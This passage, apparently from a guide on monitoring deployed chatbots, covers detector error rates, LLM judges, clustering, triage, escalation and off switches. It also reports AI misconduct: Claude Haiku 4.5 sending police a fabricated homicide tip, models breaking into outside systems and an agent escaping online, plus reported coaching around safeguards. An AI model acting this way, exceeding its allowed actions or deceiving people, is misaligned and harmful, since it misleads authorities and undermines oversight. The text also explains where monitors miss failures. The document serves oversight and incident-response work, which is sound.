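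**A trained classifier** is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories. Anthropic has published some of the few error rates from a large working system, for classifiers that stop its Claude models from helping with weapons such as chemical and biological ones. In a 2025 test of 10,000 machine-written attacks, the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a later version. At 200,000 conversations a day, those rates would mean about 760 and 100 refusals. The subject is narrow and Anthropic spent years on it, so a retailer's first classifier for detecting unfair treatment of customers would probably do much worse.

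**An LLM judge** is a second model that receives the conversation, the written policy and a question such as "Did the assistant promise anything the policy doesn't allow?" The retailer can change what the judge looks for by editing a sentence. The LLM graders that Yang and colleagues used agreed with people about 96% of the time. At that rate, a judge checking 200,000 conversations a day would disagree with people about 8,000 times a day. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals use LLM judges for frequent, cheap screening and have people review what the judges flag. They add that someone has to validate the judge too, separately for each thing it judges.

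**User reports** don't require a detector, but few people send them. Users of New York's chatbot rated about 3% of its answers in the summer of 2025. If the retailer's customers reported failures at that rate and ten conversations a day went wrong, it would receive about one report every three days. Customers would probably report mistakes in their favour even less often, and they can't report a false answer that they believe.

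Staff are easy to overlook because what they notice doesn't appear on any dashboard. The warehouse worker who unpacks the dresser, or the clerk who hears "but your chatbot told me" for the fourth time that week, may know about a problem before the engineers do, so they need a way to report it. Problems can reach the press and social media without any reporting channel from the retailer, but finding out that way usually does the most damage.

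Few people have checked which detectors work best. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on monitoring machine learning systems, of which 78 presented a method or tool. Of these, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported only offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated monitoring in a live system. The evidence on generative AI came mostly from industry sources and vendors' claims. A retailer that buys a monitor should therefore measure its error rates on the retailer's own conversations.

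### How many alerts are real

Suppose one conversation in 20,000, or ten a day, contains a failure that the retailer knows to look for. To save money, an LLM judge checks a random 10% of each day's conversations, which contain one failure on average. The judge flags 80% of the failures it checks (its recall), so the retailer can expect 0.8 true alerts a day. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the good conversations it checks (its false-alarm rate). Since it checks almost 20,000 of those, it produces about 20 false alerts a day.

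Each conversation therefore has a probability of 1/20,000 × 0.1 × 0.8, or four in a million, of being a failure that the judge checks and flags. The chance that this happens to none of the day's conversations is

(1 − 0.000004)^200,000 ≈ 0.45

so on about 55% of days the retailer catches at least one failure. Checking every conversation changes some of these figures and leaves one alone:

| | 10% checked | All checked |
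|---|---|---|
| True alerts a day | 0.8 | 8 |
| False alerts a day | 20 | 200 |
| Chance of at least one true alert in a day | 55% | 99.97% |
| Average wait for a true alert | 30 hours | 3 hours |
| Share of alerts that are true | 1 in 26 | 1 in 26 |

The last row stays the same because checking ten times as many conversations multiplies the true and false alerts equally. If q is the failure rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is

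qr / (qr + (1 − q)f)

and the fraction of conversations checked doesn't appear in it. For half the alerts to be true, f would have to fall to about 0.004%, which is 25 times lower. Alternatively, failures could become more common, which nobody wants.

If each alert takes three minutes to review, the sampled version needs about an hour of review a day, and full coverage needs more than ten. Because 25 of every 26 alerts will be false alarms, reviewers may also start to dismiss them without reading carefully. If they do, the combined recall of the judge and the reviewers will be lower than the judge's 80%.

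Full coverage is worth this much work only for some failures. If an outdated policy document causes the same wrong answer ten times a day, one true alert is enough for staff to find the cause and search the log for the other affected customers, and a day's delay is tolerable. But if the failure is a bad reply to someone in danger, finding one such conversation doesn't help the person in the next, and a 10% sample misses at least nine in ten of them. Sampling is also slow to catch rare failures. For a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, the average wait is about two months with the 10% sample and about six days with full coverage.

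A second check can reduce false alerts. Suppose the retailer checks everything, then passes the 208 daily alerts to a slower and more careful judge that keeps 90% of the true ones and dismisses 95% of the false ones. About seven true alerts and ten false ones remain, so roughly two in five are real. This assumes the two judges make unrelated mistakes. If the same awkward phrasing causes both to err, the improvement will be smaller.

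*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search of about 481 million transcripts, which Anthropic ran after its models broke into outsiders' systems during security tests. The first stage scanned for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and removed 98% of the transcripts. Claude then reviewed the remaining 9.2 million, far too many for people to read. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious, which is one incident for about every 2.3 million transcripts Claude reviewed.

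### Failures nobody has described yet

Rules, classifiers and judges all need some description of what to look for. The retailer has described wrong refunds, so its judge checks the refund in the dresser conversation, finds it correct and passes the conversation. Better accuracy wouldn't help, because even a judge that caught every wrong refund would pass this one.

The retailer could ask the judge a broader question, such as whether anything in the conversation should worry the company. OpenAI's researchers found ChatGPT's "calculator hacking" with an open-ended audit of this kind. But a vague question will probably raise the false-alarm rate, which the formula above shows must be very low when failures are rare.

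Clustering doesn't need a description beforehand. Anthropic described an early system of this kind, Clio, in December 2024. It works in four steps:

1. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups the ones that are close together.
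3. A model gives each group a title and a description.
4. It arranges the groups into broader and narrower topics for staff to browse.

In a test on artificial conversations whose topics Anthropic already knew, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Clio also found a network of accounts that were producing spam for search engines. Each conversation looked harmless, so a judge reading them one at a time would have had little reason to flag any of them. Anthropic compared Clio's groups with the output of its existing classifiers and found that the classifiers had been flagging harmless conversations, such as those in which job seekers asked for advice on their CVs.

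Later work has the same aim. Anthropic has used Clio since 2025 for regular studies of how people use Claude at work. Also in 2025, OpenAI published a large study of ChatGPT use in which models sorted the messages and no researcher read them. It used categories chosen in advance, so it was less suited to finding surprises. Google researchers presented Urania, which adds a mathematical limit on how much any one person's conversation can affect the published summaries.

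Clustering finds patterns, so it is poor at catching a failure that has happened only once. It also helps only if somebody looks at the groups and recognises what matters. A group labelled "Customers whose drawers fell out" would alarm a reviewer, but software that divides topics less finely might put those conversations under "Customers returning dressers", which would not alarm anyone.

Combining weak signals from different places can also help. Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses one model to write discharge notes, patient instructions and appointment records. Staff occasionally notice missing information in each, but too rarely for anyone to act. If the hospital put the cases together, it would see that the model drops information when its input exceeds a certain length. The retailer could easily be in the same position, with one complaint about drawers made to its returns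 assistant, two to its assembly assistant and another by phone.

The simplest way to find an unforeseen failure is for a person to read randomly chosen conversations. By the rule of three, someone who reads 100 a day has a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 problem within a month. For a one-in-20,000 problem, the average wait is 200 days. Random reading is therefore a good way to find common problems that nobody thought of, but not rare ones. What it finds also depends heavily on the reader. An employee who knows about product recalls would stop at the conversation about the falling drawer, while a contractor with a checklist about tone and refunds might not. Readers will also change their criteria as they read, and the retailer can use what they learn to update its prompt and its judge.

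For a small deployer, reading the logs may be enough to find failures. New York's chatbot received about 36 questions a day in the summer of 2025, so one employee could have read every answer.

Random samples also give a rough estimate of how much the monitors miss. Suppose a reader checks 3,000 conversations that the judge passed and finds no failures. The rate of missed failures could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 200 a day. If the judge's recall really is 80%, it misses two a day, and a sample of 3,000 is much too small to confirm that. The retailer can learn more by planting failures. If it adds 100 invented bad conversations to the judge's input and the judge flags 80, its recall for conversations like those is probably between 71% and 87%. This doesn't measure the judge's recall for failures nobody has thought of, because the retailer can't plant those.

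### The false tip in Philadelphia

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. This happened in the company's own testing, not in a customer chatbot. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other unintended actions, and says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

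The model was told to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions, which forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". On a page about a killing, the model found a form for witnesses and wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description.

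The police didn't notice the tip either, because their system marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), and published its report two days later.

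The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". By these dates, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it, so faster reporting alone would have made little difference. The evidence was in the logs from the first night. A monitor that looked for broken instructions might well have missed it, because the instructions didn't clearly cover what the model did. The model hadn't logged in or bought anything, and whether a false tip counts as "destructive" is arguable. A simple rule that flagged every form submitted to an outside website would probably have caught the tip that night, along with many harmless submissions.

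Detection can also be slow because a search leaves out relevant transcripts, as happened with Anthropic's earlier security incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and staff found these only in August, while collecting material for the outside evaluation group METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Improving a monitor's recall doesn't help with transcripts it never receives. Developers therefore have good reason to log which monitors checked each conversation, and to compare the total number of conversations with the number the monitors received.

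A live monitor can act before the harm is done. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a classifier for internal use that checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much better than finding a transcript weeks later, but it makes false alarms more disruptive because each one interrupts legitimate work. The classifier also still depends on a description of what to look for. The model that wrote to the Philadelphia police was supposed to have web access, so a check for unexpected internet access might not have stopped it.

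After finding the tip, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Anthropic had the log but, even with its staff and models, took ten weeks to notice the tip. Most deployers should expect to be no quicker unless they decide beforehand which actions they will always review.

### The cost to privacy

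Customers tell a returns assistant more than its owner might expect. In the examples so far, they have mentioned a father's death, a mother in hospital and a child's injury, and people tell general chatbots far more intimate things. Most don't expect a stranger to read what they write. Thieves can also steal a log, staff can browse it out of curiosity, and a court can demand it. If another company hosts the LLM judge, it receives the conversations too.

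The retailer can reduce these risks, but nearly every method also makes some failures harder to find.

Software can remove names, addresses and order numbers before anyone reads a conversation. It works fairly well on standard formats, but less well on a sentence that identifies someone indirectly, such as "I'm the only vet in the village". It should leave a label in place of what it removes. Otherwise a reviewer couldn't see that the assistant had given out somebody's address, as Meta's agent Muse did.

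A deployer can have software scan every conversation, let people read only the flagged ones and a small random sample, and record who opened which conversation. This is probably the best compromise for most deployers. Each false alarm then also reduces privacy, because a reviewer reads a conversation that contains no failure. In the example with full coverage, reviewers would open 200 such conversations a day to find eight failures.

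Deleting logs early limits what a thief or a curious employee can find. But if Anthropic had deleted its test logs after 30 days, it could not have found the Philadelphia tip on day 72. Test logs contain little about real customers, so keeping them is easy to justify. For real conversations, the retailer could delete the text after a month or two and keep the versions, document names and tool calls longer. Those records are less revealing than the messages but would still show what the assistant did.

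The retailer can also limit its reading to the conversations of people who allow it, as OpenAI did in its replays. People who refuse may use a chatbot differently, perhaps because they discuss more sensitive things, so this sample will underrepresent failures that mainly affect them. The retailer might reasonably run automated safety checks on everyone's conversations and ask permission for any other use, provided it explains this plainly before the chat starts.

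Deployers that use the same model could warn each other about its faults without sharing conversations. Kellogg and colleagues suggest this for hospitals, which would have to record their use of models in a standard way.

Summaries like Clio's protect privacy best. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or users, because describing it could identify someone. The same rule would hide the first few reports of falling drawers, when a warning would help most. If the retailer keeps only the summaries, it may eventually learn that the drawers are falling out, but it will have no way to tell which customers reported it.

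## Deciding what is serious and who must act: triage and escalation

One evening, the retailer's monitors flag two conversations. In one, the assistant told a customer to pay £40 to have a table collected that had arrived broken. In the other, it correctly told a man when his sofa would arrive, and he replied that he won't be around to sit on it, which may mean he is suicidal.

Someone has to triage each alert, which means deciding how serious it is and how soon it needs action. They may also have to escalate it by passing it to someone with more authority or expertise, inside or outside the company.

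The wrong charge is a fault in the chatbot. Other customers have probably received the same answer, and an engineer who finds the cause can correct it for all of them. The man's message suggests that one person is in danger, and no change to the software will help him tonight. The retailer needs someone who can judge the risk of suicide, which few engineers can do. If he had threatened the delivery driver, the retailer would need someone who can assess threats and knows when to call the police.

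The two kinds of alert should therefore go to different people. A single queue that ranked alerts by how many customers they affect would always put the man last. Some conversations need both kinds of expert. When the chatbot Tessa gave diet advice to someone with an eating disorder, one person needed to check on her and another needed to stop the same advice from reaching anyone else. The safest way to handle a conversation like that is to open two cases, so that neither team assumes the other has dealt with it.

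### A severity scale for faults

For faults in the chatbot, the retailer could use a scale like this one. The times and limits are only illustrative.

| Level | Worst harm that could readily follow | Can the retailer undo it? | Goes up a level if | First action within | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Death or serious injury | No | Already the highest | 15 minutes, day or night | The person on call, alone |
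| 2 | Minor injury, leaked personal details or a loss the customer can't afford | Partly | It is still happening | One hour, day or night | The incident lead |
| 3 | Lost money or time | Yes, with a refund or correction | It has reached over 1,000 people and is still happening | The same working day | The manager responsible for the assistant |
| 4 | Annoyance or embarrassment | There is little to undo | It has reached over 1,000 people and is still happening | A week | The assistant's team, as part of its normal work |

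Staff set a starting severity level based on the harm and whether the retailer can undo it. Then they check how many people the fault has reached and whether it is still happening. The incident lead is in charge of the response. Microsoft advises that the lead need not be the most expert technical person, as long as everyone knows who has the authority to decide.

The most serious alerts go to the person on call, who is probably the most junior decision-maker in the table, because 15 minutes is too short to reach a director in the middle of the night. The person on call decides only the first step, such as pausing the assistant, and the incident lead then takes over.

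The harm has to come first, because a possible death should outrank any number of spelling mistakes. Scoring each factor from 1 to 4 and adding the scores could rank the two equally. A fault that could kill someone and has happened once would score 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10, and a spelling mistake that every customer can still see would score 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10.

### Three alerts

The first alert is about the £40 collection charge. A search of the log shows that an outdated policy document has caused the same wrong answer 300 times in a month. The retailer owes its customers up to £12,000, which it can repay, so the fault starts at level 3. It is still happening, but it stays at level 3 because it has reached fewer than 1,000 people. The manager has the document removed that day. If the alert arrives on a Friday night, it can wait until Monday, because the delay will produce perhaps 30 more wrong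 answers, too few to justify waking anyone.

Next, a customer asks whether a mattress contains latex, and the assistant wrongly says it doesn't. For most buyers this would be a level 4 incident, a wrong detail in a product description. But this customer said earlier in the conversation that latex once put her son in hospital, so the incident is level 1. The person on call phones her immediately and stops the assistant from answering questions about materials.

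Microsoft's guidance similarly compares a model that gets medical information wrong with one that gets trivia wrong. It says that standard security measures can't fully capture how much it matters in AI incidents who is affected and how. In the mattress case, the same sentence is trivia to most customers but medical information to one. Someone who saw only the flagged reply would choose the wrong level, so an alert should include the whole conversation. Other customers may have asked about latex for the same reason without saying so, so staff also need to find everyone who received that answer.

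The last alert comes from the clustering software, which has grouped three conversations about drawers falling out of a dresser. Nobody has been badly hurt, but a heavy drawer could seriously injure a toddler, so this is level 1 too. Pausing the assistant wouldn't help, because the danger comes from the dresser. The person on call has to wake the product safety manager, who can stop sales and warn owners. The level determines how fast someone must act, but the person on call also needs a list of whom to wake for each kind of danger.

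No severity table will cover every case, and Microsoft describes severity scales as guides to judgement that cannot replace it. When staff hesitate between two levels, they should usually choose the higher one and lower it later. Microsoft says that escalating unnecessarily does little harm, that delay can do a great deal, and that nobody should get into trouble for raising an alarm early. Early escalation works best if someone screens the alerts first, because monitors raise many false alarms and a person woken by 20 of them will respond more slowly to the next alert.

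### Tumbler Ridge

Microsoft's advice suits alerts that stay inside the company. If the person on call is wrong about the mattress, the result is an awkward phone call. But a mistaken report to the police can bring armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The managers decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

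The teenager opened a second account. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. More than two dozen other people were hurt. OpenAI found the second account only after the police released her name.

The monitors worked in June 2025, and people read the flagged material. Not calling the police was a triage decision, unlike the failure to detect the second account.

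OpenAI explained that decision to Canadian ministers about two weeks after the shooting. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that the account had shown no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, so staff can now identify a risk even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the same account today, the company would refer it to the police.

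The wording of the threshold has hardly changed, though. A company spokeswoman gave the old standard as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". In OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published two months after the letter, the company still says it notifies the police of an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. The difference is in what evidence can meet the standard. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that even under the old standard, the employees who wanted to call the police saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others". Both sides of the argument used nearly the same words but disagreed about whether they applied. A company that wants consistent decisions needs worked examples of borderline cases as well as a standard.

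O'Leary told the ministers about several other changes:

- Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases.
- OpenAI would set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.
- ChatGPT would direct people in distress to services in their own country or region.
- OpenAI would improve its detection of banned users who open new accounts.
- It would periodically review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence.

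OpenAI later described its full process for escalating conversations. Software flags a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the conversation for more detailed review. Cases that suggest serious harm go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and the most dangerous of those go to the police. Users can appeal a ban.

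O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so at least part of the revision probably came before the shooting. If OpenAI had then reviewed the accounts it had recently banned for violence, it might have reported this one in time. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked for a similar review in March 2026, covering every message the company had flagged in the past year. Any deployer that loosens its criteria should also review the cases it closed under the old ones.

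### What is established and what is disputed

OpenAI acknowledges that it flagged, reviewed and banned the account, made no referral, and missed the second account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April 2026 for not alerting the police. The description of the staff debate comes from the Wall Street Journal. The main disputes are over who made the decision, what ChatGPT told the user, and whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report her.

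Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April. On 2 September, people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints, with a new allegation. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that, according to the plaintiffs, OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the police. The complaints allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. One complaint says the decision not to tell the police was made by Lehane "or by someone in his chain of command", with Altman's approval. It makes this claim "on information and belief", which means the plaintiffs believe it but do not know it first-hand.

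Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public-relations factors play no part. In the statement Bond quotes, he does not name who made the decision. Nobody outside the company can yet tell which account is right. The accounts conflict over who decided and why, but neither side denies that OpenAI considered a referral and chose not to make one.

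Mother Jones has reported, partly from unnamed sources, that ChatGPT advised the user on getting around its safeguards and praised an ammunition device she had made. OpenAI replied in a court filing on 7 December that the plaintiffs had quoted the conversations selectively. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company said ChatGPT had refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the number of refusals doesn't show what ChatGPT wrote when it didn't refuse. For triage, a person should probably review any user whom the chatbot has refused hundreds of times, whatever the individual messages contain.

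The public may soon be able to judge the conversations for itself. On 3 December, a federal judge in California mostly refused to keep secret the court papers that quote them (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). She allowed narrow redactions, for example to remove advice on making weapons. The parties still have to negotiate over the complete logs.

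The legal question remains open. In the 7 December filing, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. In September it had argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia's courts (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province preferred California and announced its own suit there three days later, complaining that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history. OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*).

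Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. It would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). British Columbia wants more, and in September its attorney general asked for a change to the Criminal Code.

### Arguments for and against a lower threshold

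One argument for reporting more users to the police is that people planning an attack have no reason to tell a chatbot the place, the weapon and the date, so a company that waits for all three will miss most of them. The police may also know things that the company doesn't. In Tumbler Ridge, they had been to the family's home after the teenager started a fire, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026). She had also posted about guns on Reddit and apparently built a simulation of a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox. Each sign is weak on its own, but an officer who knew about both the fire and the chats might have taken each more seriously.

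The police already knew she was unstable, and nobody knows whether a tip about violent scenarios in a chatbot would have led them to search the house or remove any guns. By not alerting them, OpenAI lost a chance to prevent the attack, but the size of that chance is unknown.

On the other hand, attackers are so rare that most of the extra reports would be about people who were never going to hurt anyone. Some would be novelists, and others people who confided a violent thought because it frightened them. A police visit could get them fired or put them in danger. When OpenAI announced in 2025 that it might refer users to the police, Futurism questioned how the company would find a user's precise location and how it would stop people from making threats while posing as someone else. Such impersonation would be a variant of "swatting", in which a hoaxer sends armed police to a victim's home.

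Reporting could also stop people from seeking help. Someone who suspects that a chatbot reports its users may stop mentioning violent or suicidal thoughts, and then the chatbot can't suggest a crisis line. When OpenAI announced its policy, it excluded self-harm from police referrals because such conversations are so private, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. Dangerous users can also switch to another chatbot. According to OpenAI's December filing, the Tumbler Ridge user disliked ChatGPT's more cautious replies in autumn 2025 and wrote that she would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. This is one user, as described by a defendant, but it suggests that strictness at one company can move a problem elsewhere.

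The public doesn't have the numbers needed to compare these harms. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. To judge a threshold for reporting violence, one would need a similar count of referrals, the number that led the police to a real danger, and the number of attackers the company had seen but not reported. The police would have to supply some of these figures.

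Even without those numbers, a deployer can distinguish between lowering the threshold for sending cases to an expert inside the company and lowering it for sending them to the police. More expert review takes staff time and reduces privacy somewhat. The downsides of more police reports are much greater and fall mostly on users. A deployer can therefore set a low threshold for expert review and a higher one for police reports.

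In the Tumbler Ridge case, a more sensitive monitor would have made no difference in June 2025, because about a dozen people were already discussing the account. A rule for handling reviewers' recommendations might have helped. When trained reviewers recommend reporting an account to the police, the company could do so unless named people give written reasons not to. This would add far fewer reports than lowering the threshold for everyone, because it applies only to cases that have already worried a trained reviewer. Reviewers might become more hesitant to recommend a report once they knew it would usually go to the police, so the company would have to check whether they were still recommending reports.

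A ban is a poor substitute for a referral to the police. It stops the person from using the chatbot to plan, but it also stops the company from seeing what someone it considers potentially dangerous is doing. If the company leaves the account open so that staff can watch it, it is serving and secretly monitoring a person it fears. If staff ban someone for violence and decide not to call the police, they should at least set a date to reconsider that decision and watch for a new account. In less urgent cases, the company can also contact people other than the police. OpenAI can notify the parents of a teenager in acute distress if they have linked their accounts, and in April it was planning to let adults name a trusted contact.

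It helps that the retailer knows the man's address from his sofa order, but it employs nobody who assesses suicide risk. The assistant can give him a crisis line's number without waiting for a human. A trained member of staff or a contracted crisis service can then read the conversation and phone him. If he seems to be in immediate danger, they should call an ambulance and not let a dispute about thresholds delay them.

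### Who may decide alone

The retailer can settle in advance who has the power to make each decision. The safeguarding lead in the table below is the employee responsible for customers who may be at risk.

| Decision | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Pause the assistant | Anyone on call, alone |
| Call emergency services because someone seems about to come to harm | Any trained reviewer, alone |
| Report a less urgent danger to the police | A reviewer and the safeguarding lead together |
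| Reject a reviewer's recommendation to report | The safeguarding lead and an outside adviser together, in writing |

One person can act alone in an emergency, but two must agree to involve the police in a less urgent case, because a mistake would harm someone who isn't there to object. Two must also agree to reject a recommendation, because hardly anyone would notice if that decision were wrong. If the safeguarding lead and the adviser disagree, the recommendation stands.

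The table includes no public relations staff. They need to know about a police report so that they can answer questions, but they can learn of it after the decision. Keeping them out of the decision would be sensible whoever is right about Lehane, because it removes a conflict of interest and makes it easy for the company to rebut the accusation that it put its image first.

The table includes an outside adviser because everyone else in it works for the retailer. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at safety systems are those who make money from them. A paid adviser is not fully independent either, but can at least disagree without risking a career at the retailer.

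### Recording disagreement

Suppose a customer's wardrobe has arrived broken for the third time, and he writes that the next driver "had better not come alone". One reviewer wants to call the police, and the safeguarding lead and the adviser don't. A useful record would fit on half a page:

- Recommendation: report him, because he knows when the driver will arrive.
- Decision: no report. He mentions no weapon and has complained angrily before without threatening anyone.
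- Precautions: cancel Thursday's delivery and have a manager phone him.
- What would change the decision: another threat, or an attempt to find out the driver's name.
- Next review: Friday, by someone who took no part in this decision.

The reviewer should write the first line personally, since a summary by the people who disagreed may weaken it. The fourth line is probably the most valuable, because if the customer writes again a month later, whoever is on duty will know that a second threat matters, even if everyone involved in the first decision is on holiday.

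Records also let the retailer learn from its mistakes. After a year, it can check what happened in the cases where reviewers objected. If the reviewers were often right, its criteria are too strict.

A written objection may well end up in court as evidence that the company knew of the danger, which may worry its lawyers and will make some staff write more guardedly. But without a record, the company has to rely on people's memories of a conversation months or years earlier. If OpenAI has a dated note of who made the decision in June 2025 and why, it could settle much of the argument about Lehane.

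### Staff on call

A 40-hour working week leaves 128 hours uncovered, and people in distress often write at night. The retailer needs two rotas, one of engineers who can pause the assistant and one of people who can respond to a customer in danger. It can hire an outside service for the second. Each rota also needs a deputy, because the person on duty will eventually miss a call.

The small shop, with 200 conversations a day, can't staff a rota. Its owner could let the assistant answer only during opening hours. At other times, a fixed message could give the shop's hours and the numbers for emergency services and a crisis line. This is less convenient for the shop, but it's better than running the chatbot overnight when nobody is available to step in.

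Reviewing these conversations is also hard on reviewers. Microsoft warns that violent and exploitative material has measurable psychological effects that build up over days or weeks, and that exhausted reviewers make worse judgements. It recommends planned breaks, structured handovers between shifts and support from colleagues who have done the same work. Some of its suggestions come from content moderation teams, which have dealt with this for years. Some teams also take short breaks for visual or spatial activities to reduce the effects of what they have seen.

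Kwon said that OpenAI's reviewers know they may face "a decision that they'll think about for the rest of their lives". Requiring two people to make the hardest decisions means no reviewer has to bear the responsibility alone. The retailer should also tell reviewers, where it can, what happened to the people they worried about, because otherwise they will mostly hear about the cases that ended badly.

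## Stopping and repairing a misbehaving chatbot

On Monday morning, the retailer adds a line to the returns assistant's system prompt: "Accept late returns after a death in the family." By the afternoon, an LLM judge has flagged a full refund on a two-year-old armchair, which the assistant gave because the customer's family hamster had died. The retailer searches the log and finds 30 similar refunds, and the assistant is issuing another every ten minutes.

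The retailer first needs containment, which limits the harm before anyone understands the cause. Working out how the model interprets "family" could take an engineer the rest of the day.

### Seven ways to intervene

The table lists the measures roughly from fastest to slowest. The times are approximate and apply only if the controls already exist.

| Measure | Time to take effect | Side effects | What it can't fix |
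|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the chatbot off | Seconds to minutes | Every customer loses it, and the phone queue grows | Promises already made and money already paid |
| Disable one feature or tool | Minutes | Customers wait for a person to do that job | What the chatbot says about the job |
| Hand some conversations to staff | Minutes, if staff are available | Wages and waiting | Cases the software doesn't recognise |
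| Add a filter | Minutes for a word list, about a day for a trained classifier | Blocks some harmless messages | The model's tendency to write such replies |
| Edit the system prompt | Minutes to write, hours to test | Can change unrelated replies | Behaviour that persists despite instructions |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Minutes for a prompt, about an hour for code, about a day for a large model | Loses every improvement made since | Faults the earlier version also had |
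| Retrain the model | Weeks or months | Can introduce new faults | Anything that happens in the meantime |

Switching a chatbot off works whatever the cause of the fault, so it suits the most serious faults. But about 140 customers start a conversation with the retailer's assistant every minute, and one of them may need a crisis line, so the page that replaces the assistant should still show the crisis line's number.

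For the hamster refunds, disabling the refund tool is a better first step. It stops the payments within minutes and lets the assistant keep answering other questions. However, the prompt still contains the instruction to accept these returns, so the assistant may continue to promise refunds it can no longer pay.

Staff could take over the refunds instead. If one conversation in 20 involves a refund, staff would have 10,000 refunds to handle a day. At five minutes each, the retailer would need over 100 clerks. It would do better to hand over only the late returns, which ordinary code can pick out by comparing dates. Two or three clerks could handle 200 of those a day.

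The repair is easy this time because the trouble started with the new line. The retailer can go back to Sunday's prompt, which takes no longer than writing a new one and is much safer, since hundreds of thousands of customers have already used it. But bereaved customers will lose their exception until somebody words it better.

Rolling back a model is harder. A retailer that rents its model from a provider can return to the old version only if that provider still offers it, and usually can't retrain the model.

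### How fast an off switch can be

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central off switch for its research systems, where models train, take tests and process data. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the switch halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes the delay to servers storing recent permissions for a short time. A job needs permission each time it requests more output from the model, and the system refuses once a monitor has marked the job, but the job can continue until its stored permission expires. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. ChatGPT and the company's other public services have separate emergency controls.

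The 35 seconds are counted from when the order to stop arrives. In September 2026, an OpenAI research agent that had got onto the internet ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a faster switch doesn't help anyone notice the problem or decide what to do.

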